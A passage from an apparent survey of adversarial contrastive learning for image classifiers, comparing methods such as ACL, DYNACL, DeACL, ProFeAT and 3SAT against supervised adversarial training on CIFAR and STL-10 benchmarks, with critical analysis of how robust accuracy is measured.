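where v and v′ are clean augmented views of the image x, and ℓ adds up the contrastive losses between all pairs of the three. The reasoning is that an attacker will perturb a whole photograph at test time, so training should do the same. The table shows how the choice of views affects accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, with a clean linear head.

| Views in the loss | Clean | PGD, 8/255 |
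|---|---|---|
| One augmented view attacked, the other clean | 77.07 | 42.12 |
| Both augmented views attacked | 73.12 | 42.48 |
| Both augmented views, attacked and clean | 74.22 | 43.51 |
| Original image attacked, both augmented views clean | 80.17 | 50.19 |
| The same, plus a high-frequency view | 80.85 | 50.45 |

Moving the attack to the original image raised robust accuracy by nearly seven points and clean accuracy by about six. The high-frequency view keeps only the image's fine detail, on the theory that attackers mostly alter fine detail. It raised accuracy under PGD by 0.26 points, too little to count as an effect.

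The seven-point gain probably overstates the true improvement, because AdvCL's lead over ACL shrank from 7.6 points under PGD to 3.4 under AutoAttack. AdvCL's accuracy fell from 50.45% to 42.57%, while ACL's fell from 42.87% to 39.13%.

Fang, He and colleagues, in *3SAT*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, returned to the same idea. They built on BYOL and added a term that measures how far an attack moves the features of the original image:

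BYOL loss on two augmented views + a(t) · ‖features of x − features of x + δ‖²

Here the features are scaled to length 1, and x's come from BYOL's slowly updated encoder. An image and its attacked copy are so similar that an untrained encoder can satisfy the second term by giving almost the same output for everything. With a constant weight on this term, training collapsed. Fang and colleagues therefore increase the weight gradually:

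a(t) = max(0, (t − W)/(T − W))

During the first W epochs, the encoder learns only from the BYOL loss. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 24.96% with W = 0 to 28.04% with W = 200 and 29.01% with W = 400. The CIFAR-10 runs used W = 0, so the attack term started small and grew from the first epoch.

When they attacked augmented views instead, the adversarial loss stayed high and pretraining failed. This agrees with Luo and colleagues' diagnosis, although such attacks did work in ACL, which has a different design.

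With a clean linear head on CIFAR-10, 3SAT scored 49.73% under AutoAttack, compared with DYNACL's 45.04%, and its clean accuracy was almost 12 points higher. But it also replaced the contrastive loss with BYOL's and removed the separate batch normalisation for attacked images, so the gain cannot be attributed to unaugmented attacks alone. Fang and colleagues also report 66.79% after adversarial fine-tuning. That figure is more than 16 points above every earlier self-supervised method in their comparison and needs independent confirmation.

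Surprisingly, separate normalisation sets lowered 3SAT's robust accuracy to 38.42%, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found that ACL needed them. This is possibly because ACL's attacked branch can learn useful features from its own contrastive task. 3SAT's attacked branch only has to keep features from changing, so it depends on the clean branch for everything else, and separate normalisation may weaken its link to that branch.

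### Recognising images instead of classes

AdvCL addresses the mismatch between image identity and class with pseudo-labels, which are class labels estimated by an algorithm. It computes image features with an existing encoder, groups them into k clusters with k-means, and uses each image's cluster number as its pseudo-label. During pretraining, AdvCL adds supervised adversarial training on these pseudo-labels to its contrastive loss.

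DYNACL++ uses pseudo-labels only after pretraining:

1. Cluster the training images using features from the clean branch, which has better clean accuracy.
2. Freeze the adversarial branch and train a linear head for 10 epochs to predict the cluster numbers.
3. Unfreeze the encoder and train the whole network on the same pseudo-labels for 25 epochs with the TRADES loss.

Luo and colleagues tested this stage with and without the augmentation schedule. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent.

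| Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ACL | 79.32 | 37.62 |
| ACL with the pseudo-label stage | 77.40 | 43.24 |
| DYNACL | 77.41 | 45.04 |
| DYNACL++ | 79.81 | 46.46 |

The pseudo-label stage alone added 5.62 points to ACL's robust accuracy, so the mismatch between images and classes probably matters too. But the same stage added only 1.42 points after the augmentation schedule. The two remedies may therefore partly fix the same problem, perhaps because both produce clearer groups of same-class images, which would help a classifier.

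In AdvCL, pseudo-labels raised PGD accuracy from 48.89% to 50.45% and clean accuracy from 77.73% to 80.85%. The best result used clusters from an encoder trained on ImageNet, so AdvCL had access to extra images. These made little difference in the original ablation, where clusters from an encoder trained only on CIFAR-10 gave 50.10% PGD accuracy and 80.34% clean accuracy.

Luo and colleagues got a very different result when they reran AdvCL without ImageNet. Clean accuracy was 73.23%, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 37.46%, about the same as ACL's. A different attack would not change clean accuracy, which differed by seven points, so some detail of training must differ. It is unclear whether AdvCL improves on ACL without the extra data.

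### Two hard tasks at once

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* that early methods fell short because they tried to learn useful features and make them robust at the same time. Contrastive learning works best with strong augmentation and a weak penalty on large weights, but adversarial training often needs different settings, so training both together forces a compromise.

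Their method, DeACL, separates the two tasks. The first stage trains an encoder f₁ with ordinary SimCLR for 1,000 epochs and no attacks. The second stage freezes f₁ and uses it as a teacher for a new encoder f₂, the student. For each image, the attack looks for a perturbation that moves the student's features away from the teacher's:

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of cos( f₂(x + δ), f₁(x) )

Here cos is cosine similarity. The student's weights are then updated to lower

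−cos( f₂(x), f₁(x) ) − λ · cos( f₂(x + δ), f₂(x) )

with λ = 2. The first term makes the student agree with the teacher on clean images. The second makes the student's features stay the same under attack. The teacher has almost no robustness, but this does no harm because it only ever processes clean images.

The teacher's feature vector acts like a label in supervised adversarial training, giving the student a fixed target for each image from the start. The student therefore does not have to learn which images belong together while also learning to resist attacks, so the second stage can be about as short as supervised adversarial training. Zhang, Tang and Cao (2024) note in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Training via Diverse Augmented Queries and Self-Supervised Double Perturbation* that it takes about 100 epochs, compared with 1,000 for earlier methods.

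If self-supervised learning takes M times as long as supervised learning, and adversarial training takes N times as long as ordinary training, then combining them takes about M × N times as long as ordinary supervised training. Doing one after the other takes about M + N times as long. When M and N are both 10, the combined method takes about 100 times as long, and the sequential one about 20 times.

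By a rough count, the actual methods give a similar saving. SimCLR takes 2,000 passes per image over 1,000 epochs. DeACL's second stage takes eight passes per image in each epoch, five for the attack and three for the update, or 800 over 100 epochs. The total is 2,800, one fifth of the 14,000 that ACL needs. If a suitable clean encoder already exists, only the 800 second-stage passes are needed.

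DeACL reached 45.31% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, compared with 39.13% for ACL. The student can be initialized with the teacher's weights, but a randomly initialized student still reached 44.63%, so most of DeACL's robustness does not depend on starting from those weights.

This comparison does not prove that the joint task was the main problem, because DeACL also weakened the augmentation. Its adversarial stage uses only crops and flips, without colour distortion, so Luo and colleagues' diagnosis could also explain the improvement. A fairer test would run the adversarial stage with SimCLR's full augmentations.

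### A teacher with the wrong objective

DeACL trains its student to match the features of a SimCLR teacher, which was trained to tell images apart. Addepalli, Dey and Babu (2024), in *ProFeAT*, argue that these features are a poor target for an encoder that has to separate classes and resist attacks. Features that matter for classification may be weak in the teacher, and a student that matches the strongest features can lose them.

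They first tested this without attacks, using a large network (WideResNet-34-10) on CIFAR-100. A self-supervised teacher had 70.85% accuracy, but its student had only 64.90%. A supervised teacher with 69.96% accuracy produced a student with 71.73%. The two teachers were about equally accurate, so the first student's drop in accuracy seems to come from what the self-supervised teacher had learned to do.

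Their remedy is to put a projection head on the student and compare the student with the teacher only after this head, so the student's own features can differ from the teacher's. This raised the student's accuracy from 64.90% to 73.14%, above the teacher's. They then repeated the comparison with adversarial training. The robust accuracies below were measured with GAMA, an attack that gives results close to AutoAttack's in less time.

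| Teacher | Projection head on student | Clean | GAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | No | 50.71 | 24.63 |
| Supervised, adversarially trained | No | 54.86 | 27.17 |
| Self-supervised | Yes | 57.51 | 24.10 |

The projection head improved clean accuracy by almost seven points but did not improve robust accuracy. The mismatch in objectives therefore explains much of the lost clean accuracy, but not the lack of robustness. The supervised teacher did improve robustness, but the teacher was itself robust, so the improvement may not be due to its labels.

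The complete method, ProFeAT, reuses the teacher's projection head and keeps it frozen. It applies DeACL's two loss terms both before and after the head and averages the results. In principle, the student should match the teacher only after the head and resist attacks only before it, but training with that simpler loss gave either a fragile network or collapsed features. ProFeAT also gives the teacher weakly augmented images and the student strongly augmented ones.

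On CIFAR-100 with the large network, ProFeAT scored 26.81% under AutoAttack and DeACL scored 23.82%. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, DeACL scored higher, with 48.15% against ProFeAT's 47.02%. ProFeAT's advantage may therefore depend on the size of the network.

These experiments also show that the choice of teacher and attack affects comparisons. When Addepalli and colleagues reran DeACL with their own teacher, it reached 48.15%, nearly three points above its original result. On CIFAR-10 with the large network, DeACL beat ProFeAT under PGD (57.09% against 54.50%) but trailed it under AutoAttack (48.85% against 51.95%).

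### Overfitting to the training images

A network can resist attacks on its training images and still fail on new ones. The robust generalisation gap is the difference between robust accuracy on training data and on test data. Zhang, Tang and Cao measured it for a ResNet-34 trained with DeACL, using a linear head and PGD at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 75.59% on training images and 56.55% on test images, a gap of 19 points, while the gap in clean accuracy was only about 6 points. On CIFAR-100, the robust gap was 22 points.

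They conclude that the training data are too uniform and the network too free to memorise them. Their method, DAQ-SDP, makes three changes to DeACL's second stage:

- It adds strongly augmented copies of the images. The teacher and student both see the same copy, so the teacher's features for that copy are the target.
- It uses four sets of batch normalisation, one for each combination of weak or strong augmentation and clean or attacked images. After training, it keeps only the set for weakly augmented, attacked images.
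- From epoch 60, it also perturbs the network's weights. Before each update, it makes a small change to the weights that raises the loss, then trains the network to do well despite that change. Networks whose loss stays low under small weight changes tend to do better on new data.

The ablation on CIFAR-100 gives the following accuracies in percent.

| Training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| DeACL | 51.44 | 30.68 |
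| With strong augmentation, one normalisation set | 52.27 | 31.56 |
| With strong augmentation, separate sets | 52.67 | 32.11 |
| With weight perturbation only | 51.56 | 32.37 |
| All three (DAQ-SDP) | 53.54 | 33.09 |

The results are averages of five runs, with robust accuracy varying by at most ±0.35 points. Strong augmentation and weight perturbation each helped by more than this, while separate normalisation added only 0.55 points. Under AutoAttack, DAQ-SDP improved on DeACL by 1.23 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.11 on CIFAR-100. With the smaller ResNet-18, it brought no improvement under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

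Most of the overfitting remained with DAQ-SDP. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was 75.27% on training images and 58.50% on test images, a gap of about 17 points, down from 19.

### Whether strong augmentation helps or hurts

Luo and colleagues found that strong augmentation damages robustness. The DAQ-SDP experiment uses strong augmentation in a different way, so its results don't necessarily contradict this finding, though they seem to.

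ACL has to match two attacked views of a photograph that may show different parts of it in different colours. With full-strength augmentation, ACL trains on few images that look like the test set. DAQ-SDP compares each attacked image with a clean copy that has the same crop and colours, and it always includes weakly augmented images. It also starts from a baseline with weak augmentation, where overfitting is more likely.

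Both diagnoses can therefore be true. Training only on heavily altered images teaches robustness around images unlike those the network will be tested on, while training only on lightly altered ones makes it easier for the network to memorise the training set. DYNACL uses both kinds of images one after the other, and DAQ-SDP uses them side by side. Network size may also matter, since DAQ-SDP worked better on ResNet-34 than on the ResNet-18 that Luo and colleagues used.

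The two papers also disagree about overfitting, but they measured it differently. Luo and colleagues looked for a decline over time. They report that DYNACL's robust accuracy on test images kept rising for up to 2,000 epochs, whereas supervised adversarial training lost 12 points after its early peak. Zhang, Tang and Cao measured the gap between performance on training and test images, which can be large even while test accuracy is improving. Measuring that gap for ACL at several fixed augmentation strengths would test the explanation directly. If it is right, the gap should grow as augmentation gets weaker.

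### Separating content from style

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization*, start from a causal model of images. They assume that an image's content determines its class, that its style does not, and that the two are independent. Under this model, an augmentation changes only the style, so it should not affect how the encoder responds to an attack.

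Their adversarial invariant regularisation (AIR) enforces this with an extra loss term. For each augmented view, it multiplies two quantities:

1. how similar the attacked view's features are to those of the original image
2. how similar they are to those of the same view before the attack

Both are measured relative to the other images in the batch. The term uses the KL divergence to penalise differences between the products for two augmentations of the same image. The full method adds a second version of the term, computed without an attack.

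AIR does not directly reward resistance to attacks. If an attack moved the features equally far under both augmentations, the products would be equal and the penalty would be zero. Robustness still has to come from the adversarial contrastive loss, which may explain why AIR's gains are small. On STL-10, a dataset with larger images than CIFAR-10, adding AIR to DYNACL raised clean accuracy from 69.59% to 72.30% and robust accuracy from 46.49% to 47.66%. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 45.04% to 45.17% in the comparison by Fang and colleagues.

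The assumption that augmentation changes only style is also doubtful. A crop that covers 10% of a photograph may leave out the animal, and the blank crops Luo and colleagues found contain no information about the class. In such cases, AIR trains the encoder to respond the same way to images with different content.

### Augmentation and attack noise on the data manifold

The distinction between on-manifold and off-manifold changes may explain several of these results. This is an interpretation, because the experiments measured accuracy, not distance from a manifold.

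Flips, mild crops and small colour changes are roughly on-manifold, while PGD noise is mostly off-manifold, at least for the supervised classifiers that Stutz and colleagues tested. Contrastive training with both mild augmentation and PGD attacks therefore teaches the encoder how to treat changes along the manifold and to ignore small steps away from it.

Strong augmentation blurs this division because it can produce views that are far from any realistic photograph. The smallest crops of a CIFAR-10 image cover about 10 × 10 pixels, which SimCLR enlarges to 32 × 32, and the colours may also change. When ACL attacks such a view, it trains the encoder to resist noise around a point that is already off the manifold. This does not necessarily make the encoder stable around real photographs, just as the ImageNet encoder of Nern and colleagues was stable on some kinds of images and unstable on others.

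On this reading, DYNACL gradually moves the attacked images back towards the manifold, while AdvCL and 3SAT attack images that are already on it. DAQ-SDP trains on both kinds of images but keeps the normalisation settings for the more realistic ones.

Training and test photographs should both lie near the manifold, so the robust generalisation gap needs a further explanation. An encoder may learn to ignore noise around the training photographs but not everywhere between them. This would fit Stutz and colleagues' finding that adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training to reach the same clean accuracy.

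A direct test could use images from a known generator, as in the experiments on OM-ImageNet. Researchers could train ACL at several augmentation strengths, measure how far the augmented views lie from the generator's manifold, and check whether robustness on unaltered images falls as that distance grows.

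## How adversarial contrastive training compares with supervised adversarial training

Most of the experiments in the previous section compared label-free methods with each other, so they don't show how much robustness an encoder loses by learning without labels. That loss depends on whether the encoder is frozen or fine-tuned, and on whether labels are scarce.

### The terms of the comparison

A fair comparison keeps the network, the training images, the perturbation budget and the attack the same, and changes only how training uses the labels. The most common setup trains a ResNet-18 on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, then freezes the encoder and trains a linear head on it using clean images.

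In this setting, supervised adversarial training uses labels to train all 11 million weights of the network, while a label-free method uses them only to train the head, which has about 5,100 weights (512 features times ten classes, plus ten offsets).

The comparison also depends on the supervised baseline. In tests by Kim and colleagues, standard supervised adversarial training had 44.50% accuracy under PGD and TRADES had 48.01%. When they trained TRADES with SimCLR's strong augmentations, its accuracy fell to 42.71%. A label-free encoder with 44% accuracy would therefore beat TRADES with strong augmentations, roughly match standard adversarial training and do worse than TRADES without those augmentations.

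### Frozen encoders on CIFAR-10

The table groups scores by the paper that reports them, since training details differ between papers. All figures are percentages for a ResNet-18 at 8/255.

| Reported by | Encoder | Labels for encoder | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Supervised adversarial training | All | 81.63 | 44.50 | – |
| Kim and colleagues | TRADES | All | 77.03 | 48.01 | – |
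| Kim and colleagues | RoCL | None | 83.71 | 40.27 | – |
| Luo and colleagues | Supervised adversarial training | All | 84.35 | – | 46.23 |
| Luo and colleagues | ACL | None | 79.32 | 40.44 | 37.62 |
| Luo and colleagues | DYNACL++ | None | 79.81 | 49.21 | 46.46 |
| Addepalli and colleagues | TRADES | All | 83.74 | 49.35 | 47.60 |
| Addepalli and colleagues | RoCL | None | 79.90 | 39.54 | 23.38 |
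| Addepalli and colleagues | DeACL | None | 80.05 | 52.97 | 48.15 |
| Addepalli and colleagues | ProFeAT | None | 81.68 | 49.55 | 47.02 |

Under PGD, RoCL looked about four points worse than supervised adversarial training, but under AutoAttack, Luo and colleagues measured it at 26.12%, 20 points below their supervised baseline. RoCL loses 16 points between the last two columns, while TRADES loses less than two.

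Addepalli and colleagues treat a large difference between a model's accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack as a sign that the loss surface is too irregular for PGD to search well. DeACL shows a milder version of this difference. It beats TRADES by 3.6 points under PGD but by only about half a point under AutoAttack.

The newer methods have roughly closed the robustness gap with supervised adversarial training. DYNACL++ scores 0.23 points higher, a difference small enough to call a tie, although Luo and colleagues describe it as the first time a label-free method has done better. ProFeAT scores 0.58 points below TRADES.

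DYNACL++, DeACL and ProFeAT are about as accurate under attack as their supervised baselines, but they are less accurate on clean images, by 4.5, 3.7 and 2.1 points respectively.

The 2025 method 3SAT may be an exception. Fang and colleagues report that it scores 49.73% under AutoAttack, higher than any method in the table. Its clean accuracy, about 89%, is also higher than the supervised networks'. If other groups can reproduce these figures, labels no longer give an advantage on CIFAR-10 at this scale.

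### More classes and larger networks

On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, training with labels still gives a ResNet-18 higher accuracy. Luo and colleagues report that supervised adversarial training reaches 23.27% under AutoAttack and 58.98% on clean images, compared with 20.05% and 52.26% for DYNACL++. Addepalli and colleagues found that ProFeAT came within about half a point of supervised TRADES under attack (22.61% against 23.14%), but its clean accuracy was 5.6 points lower.

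Larger networks separate the methods further. Addepalli and colleagues repeated the comparison with WideResNet-34-10, which has about 46 million weights.

| Encoder | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 85.50 | 51.59 | 59.87 | 25.72 |
| DYNACL++ | 80.97 | 45.50 | 52.60 | 20.58 |
| DeACL | 83.83 | 48.85 | 52.92 | 23.82 |
| ProFeAT | 87.62 | 51.95 | 61.08 | 26.81 |

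On CIFAR-10, TRADES gains four points from the larger network, but DYNACL++ loses one. DYNACL++ is level with supervised training on the small network and six points behind on the large one. Part of this gap may come from a lack of tuning, since Addepalli and colleagues ran the published DYNACL code on a network for which DYNACL's designers had not reported results.

ProFeAT is the only label-free method in the table that matches TRADES at this size. Its lead in robust accuracy is 0.36 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.09 on CIFAR-100. Its lead in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 is less certain, because both methods had 61.05% clean accuracy in another experiment in the same paper. ProFeAT still led by about one point under AutoAttack in that experiment.

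These supervised baselines are all modest, using only the original training images. Leading supervised entries on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences by AutoAttack accuracy, have used much larger networks and millions of generated images. A method that matches TRADES trained on 50,000 images therefore may not match the best supervised defence.

### After adversarial fine-tuning

Fine-tuning uses labels to train an encoder that was pretrained without them. Luo and colleagues tested the same encoders with three kinds of final training stage. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack.

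| Pretraining | Clean linear head | Adversarial linear head | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 46.23 | 47.00 | 48.96 |
| RoCL | 26.12 | 29.69 | 45.02 |
| ACL | 37.62 | 40.91 | 49.46 |
| DYNACL | 45.04 | 45.72 | 50.54 |
| DYNACL++ | 46.46 | 47.95 | 50.31 |

The scores span 20 points with a clean head but less than six after fine-tuning. ACL goes from almost nine points behind supervised training to half a point ahead. DYNACL++ loses its advantage over DYNACL, probably because it mainly adds a stage of training on estimated labels, which real labels make unnecessary.

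Label-free pretraining is a good starting point even when all the labels are available. Jiang and colleagues found that starting from ACL instead of random weights raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 49.36% to 52.82%. On CIFAR-100, it raised robust accuracy from 23.07% to 28.33% and clean accuracy from 49.12% to 56.77%. The benefit was smaller with WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy rose from 55.46% to 56.72%.

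These gains were measured with PGD attacks on networks that had 1,000 extra epochs of training. Under AutoAttack, the advantage over a network that had already had supervised adversarial training was 0.50 points for ACL and 1.58 for DYNACL. This suggests that the benefit over a well-trained supervised network is small, but because the baselines differ, it does not show that the gain shrinks under a stronger attack.

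Fine-tuning on clean images, as is usual, can make a robust encoder lose nearly all its robustness, so the fine-tuning has to be adversarial too. Addepalli and colleagues took a network trained with TRADES on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned all its weights on clean images. Its robust accuracy fell from about 26% to almost zero.

### When labels are scarce

Label-free training has its clearest advantage when only a few images have labels. Jiang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a procedure in three steps:

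1. Pretrain with ACL on all 50,000 images, without labels.
2. Starting from those weights, train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images and use it to guess labels for the rest.
3. Start again from the ACL weights and run adversarial training on all the images, using the guessed labels where there are no real ones.

The baseline, UAT++, also combines guessed labels with a penalty on predictions that change under attack, but it starts without pretraining. With labels for 10% of the images, accuracy under PGD was almost equal, at 51.09% for ACL and 50.43% for UAT++. With labels for 1%, or 500 images, ACL still had 50.67%, while UAT++ fell to 30.46%. Clean accuracy with 1% of the labels was 75.66% for ACL and 41.88% for UAT++.

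The accuracy of the guessed labels explains much of this. With 500 real labels, the classifier pretrained with ACL guessed 86.73% of the training labels correctly. The one without pretraining guessed only 37.67% correctly, so most of its adversarial training used wrong labels.

Luo and colleagues later tested the same setting under AutoAttack:

| Method | Labelled images | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
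|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 500 | 74.76 | 50.46 | 45.65 |
| ACL | 5,000 | 75.14 | 50.01 | 45.47 |
| DYNACL++ | 500 | 76.77 | 51.30 | 46.95 |
| DYNACL++ | 5,000 | 78.34 | 53.00 | 48.56 |

The result holds under the stronger attack. With 500 labels, DYNACL++ reached 46.95% robust accuracy, about the same as the paper's supervised baseline with 50,000 labels (46.23%). Further adversarial fine-tuning raised the baseline to 48.96%, two points above DYNACL++. DYNACL++ also had lower clean accuracy.

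It is less clear that the pretraining has to be adversarial. Good guesses require good clean features, which ordinary SimCLR also produces. Running the same three steps from a SimCLR encoder would show how much of the gain comes from the attacks in pretraining and how much from contrastive learning alone.

STL-10 creates a similar situation by design, with 5,000 labelled training images and 100,000 unlabelled ones. Luo and colleagues report that supervised adversarial training reached 29.21% accuracy under AutoAttack and 49.38% on clean images, while DYNACL++ reached 47.21% and 70.93%. The extra unlabelled images probably explain most of the 18-point lead in robust accuracy. A supervised method that also used those images, such as UAT++, would be a fairer comparison.

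*Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime* (Gowal, Huang and colleagues, 2021) introduces BYORL, a method designed for this situation. BYORL applies adversarial training to BYOL instead of SimCLR, so it has no false negatives.

### On a different dataset

An encoder trained without labels might transfer better because it has not specialised in one set of classes. Kim and colleagues trained RoCL on one CIFAR dataset and fitted a linear head on the other. They compared the results with published ones for a larger supervised network. From CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, RoCL had 18.62% robust accuracy and the supervised network had 17.70%. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, RoCL had 15.33% and the supervised network had 11.63%.

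These leads are small compared with the 16 points the method loses when AutoAttack replaces PGD. RoCL was also less than half as robust as when trained on CIFAR-10 itself.

Addepalli and colleagues provide stronger evidence, using AutoAttack and the same network for each method. They trained encoders on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, then fitted a clean linear head on STL-10. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

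| Training data and network | TRADES | DeACL | ProFeAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 22.26 | 30.71 | 30.95 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 30.49 | 28.43 | 31.65 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 19.54 | 16.25 | 20.55 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 11.26 | 13.49 | 19.46 |

ProFeAT did best in all four cases, leading TRADES by anywhere from one point to almost nine. DeACL beat TRADES in two cases and lost in the other two, so leaving out labels does not guarantee better transfer.

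The two CIFAR-10 rows are an easy test for supervised training because nine of the ten STL-10 classes also appear in CIFAR-10. TRADES had already learned to recognise most of the target classes, yet it did no better than ProFeAT.

Adversarial fine-tuning on STL-10 for 25 epochs increased the large ProFeAT network's lead over TRADES from 1.2 points with a linear head to 3.3 when both were first trained on CIFAR-10. When both were first trained on CIFAR-100, fine-tuning reduced the lead from 8.2 points to 0.2. The leads were similar after fine-tuning on Caltech-101, which has at most 30 training images per class, at 2.7 points from CIFAR-10 and 0.2 from CIFAR-100. The fine-tuned scores use GAMA, the faster substitute for AutoAttack.

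### Under attacks that training did not include

A network trained against ℓ∞ attacks may be weak against attacks in other norms. Kim and colleagues tested this with PGD on ResNet-18 and got some of their best results for RoCL. None of the networks below were trained on ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks.

| Encoder | Clean | ℓ2, 0.25 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 7.84 | ℓ1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 81.63 | 72.26 | 59.26 | 66.74 | 55.74 |
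| TRADES | 77.03 | 68.07 | 57.93 | 62.93 | 53.79 |
| RoCL | 83.71 | 66.39 | 63.82 | 79.21 | 76.17 |

RoCL does worse than supervised adversarial training at the smaller ℓ2 budget but better in every other comparison. It leads by 20 points at the larger ℓ1 budget. Kim and colleagues conclude that keeping an image's identity stable protects against attacks in general.

The figures themselves give reason for doubt, because when an attack suddenly stops lowering accuracy as its budget grows, it has often failed to find stronger perturbations that exist. RoCL loses 17 points at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, but only another 2.6 when the budget doubles. The supervised network loses 9 points and then another 13.

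Geometry gives a check on the ℓ1 results. For an image with 3,072 values, the ℓ1 length of a perturbation is at most √3072, or about 55.4, times its ℓ2 length. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 12 can therefore use every perturbation with an ℓ2 length up to 12/55.4, or 0.217. RoCL's accuracy is 83.71% with no attack and 66.39% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, so linear interpolation gives about 69% at 0.217. A good ℓ1 attack should lower RoCL's accuracy to about 69% or less, but the measured accuracy is 76.17%.

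The same calculation for an ℓ1 budget of 7.84 gives a limit of about 74%, but the reported score is 79.21%. For the supervised network, the limits are about 76% and 74%, and both reported ℓ1 scores are well below them. The ℓ1 attack therefore seems to have missed adversarial examples for RoCL that the ℓ2 attack found.

RoCL may still have an advantage, because 69% is higher than 55.74%. But 69% is only an upper limit, and RoCL's losses under AutoAttack in the ℓ∞ norm suggest that a stronger ℓ1 attack could take it much lower. Adversarial fine-tuning also removed the advantage on ResNet-18, where RoCL then scored 56.07% at the larger ℓ1 budget, almost the same as supervised training from scratch.

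Kim and colleagues also tested black-box attacks, in which the attacker builds adversarial examples on one network and uses them against another. On examples built against a supervised adversarially trained network, RoCL had 66.76% accuracy and TRADES had 60.73%. But RoCL was also more accurate on clean images by a similar margin, and both lost about a fifth of their clean accuracy under attack, so the result is weak evidence that RoCL is more robust.

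Jiang and colleagues tested fine-tuned networks on 19 kinds of attack that were not used in training. Compared with Selfie, an older pretraining method in which a network learns to fill in missing image patches, ACL improved average accuracy by 2.42 points and did slightly worse on only one attack, Gaussian noise. This comparison does not show whether ACL also beats supervised pretraining.

### Whether both kinds of training learn the same features

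If supervised and contrastive training reach similar robustness, they may also learn similar features. Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi examined this in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*. They trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy, supervised contrastive and self-supervised contrastive losses, each with and without adversarial examples.

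They compared layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similarly two sets of features arrange the same images. Let X and Y be tables with one row per image and one column per feature, with the average of each column subtracted. In its simplest form,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result is 1 if the two sets of features are identical apart from a rotation and a change of scale, and 0 if no feature in one correlates with any feature in the other. Because rotation does not matter, CKA can compare networks whose individual features have nothing to do with each other.

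After ordinary training, networks trained with different losses had similar early layers but very different later ones. Adversarial training made the later layers much more alike. Ghofrani and colleagues conclude that adversarial training pushes networks towards a universal set of representations, regardless of the loss.

They also compared each network's features for clean images with its features for attacked ones. The two differed greatly after ordinary training, especially near the end of the network, but were similar after adversarial training. In the contrastive network, the similarity dipped in the middle layers. Adversarial fine-tuning with labels reduced the dip, and the fine-tuned contrastive network was more robust than the supervised ones.

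The second finding is close to the training objective itself, since the contrastive loss directly rewards matching features for clean and attacked images. It is more surprising that different losses lead to similar representations, but a high CKA is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because features with large variance dominate the score.

Suppose two networks share one feature with a standard deviation of 10, and each has a second feature with a standard deviation of 1 that is unrelated to anything in the other network. Their CKA is 0.9999. If the second feature separates cats from dogs in only one of the networks, the two could behave very differently on those classes despite their high similarity score.

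The contrastive networks were also undertrained, running for 200 epochs instead of the usual 1,000. The version trained without attacks reached 84.27% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.69% for the SimCLR ResNet-50 of Kim and colleagues. Longer training could make the features more or less similar. The experiment supports a broad similarity between robust networks on small images, but does not show that their features are interchangeable.

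### What each kind of training costs

Addepalli and colleagues counted the forward and backward passes each method needs per training image. Their totals for ACL and DeACL are lower than the rough counts given earlier because the totals leave out some of the clean views. Luo and colleagues measured training time for a ResNet-18 on a single RTX 3090 graphics card.

| Method | Passes per image | Hours |
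|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 1,210 | – |
| RoCL | 6,000 | – |
| ACL | 12,000 | 32.7 |
| AdvCL | 13,000 | 105.0 |
| DYNACL++ | 12,300 | 30.3 |
| DeACL | 1,700 | – |
| ProFeAT | 1,800 | – |

The counts are consistent with the earlier estimate that ACL needs about ten times as much computation as supervised training. DeACL and ProFeAT need about 1.4 to 1.5 times as many passes as TRADES, or fewer than TRADES if an existing encoder serves as the teacher. However, pass counts are a rough guide to training time. AdvCL took more than three times as long as ACL, although its count is only 8% higher.

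ProFeAT also loses little robustness when the training attack uses less compute. When Addepalli and colleagues reduced the attack from five PGD steps to two on CIFAR-100, ProFeAT's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 26.89% to 26.23%, while that of TRADES fell from 25.77% to 23.99%.

Changing the self-supervised method can also shorten training. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) adds adversarial training to EMP-SSL, which uses many patches from each image instead of two views to learn in fewer epochs. Without adversarial training, EMP-SSL was as vulnerable to attack as SimCLR.

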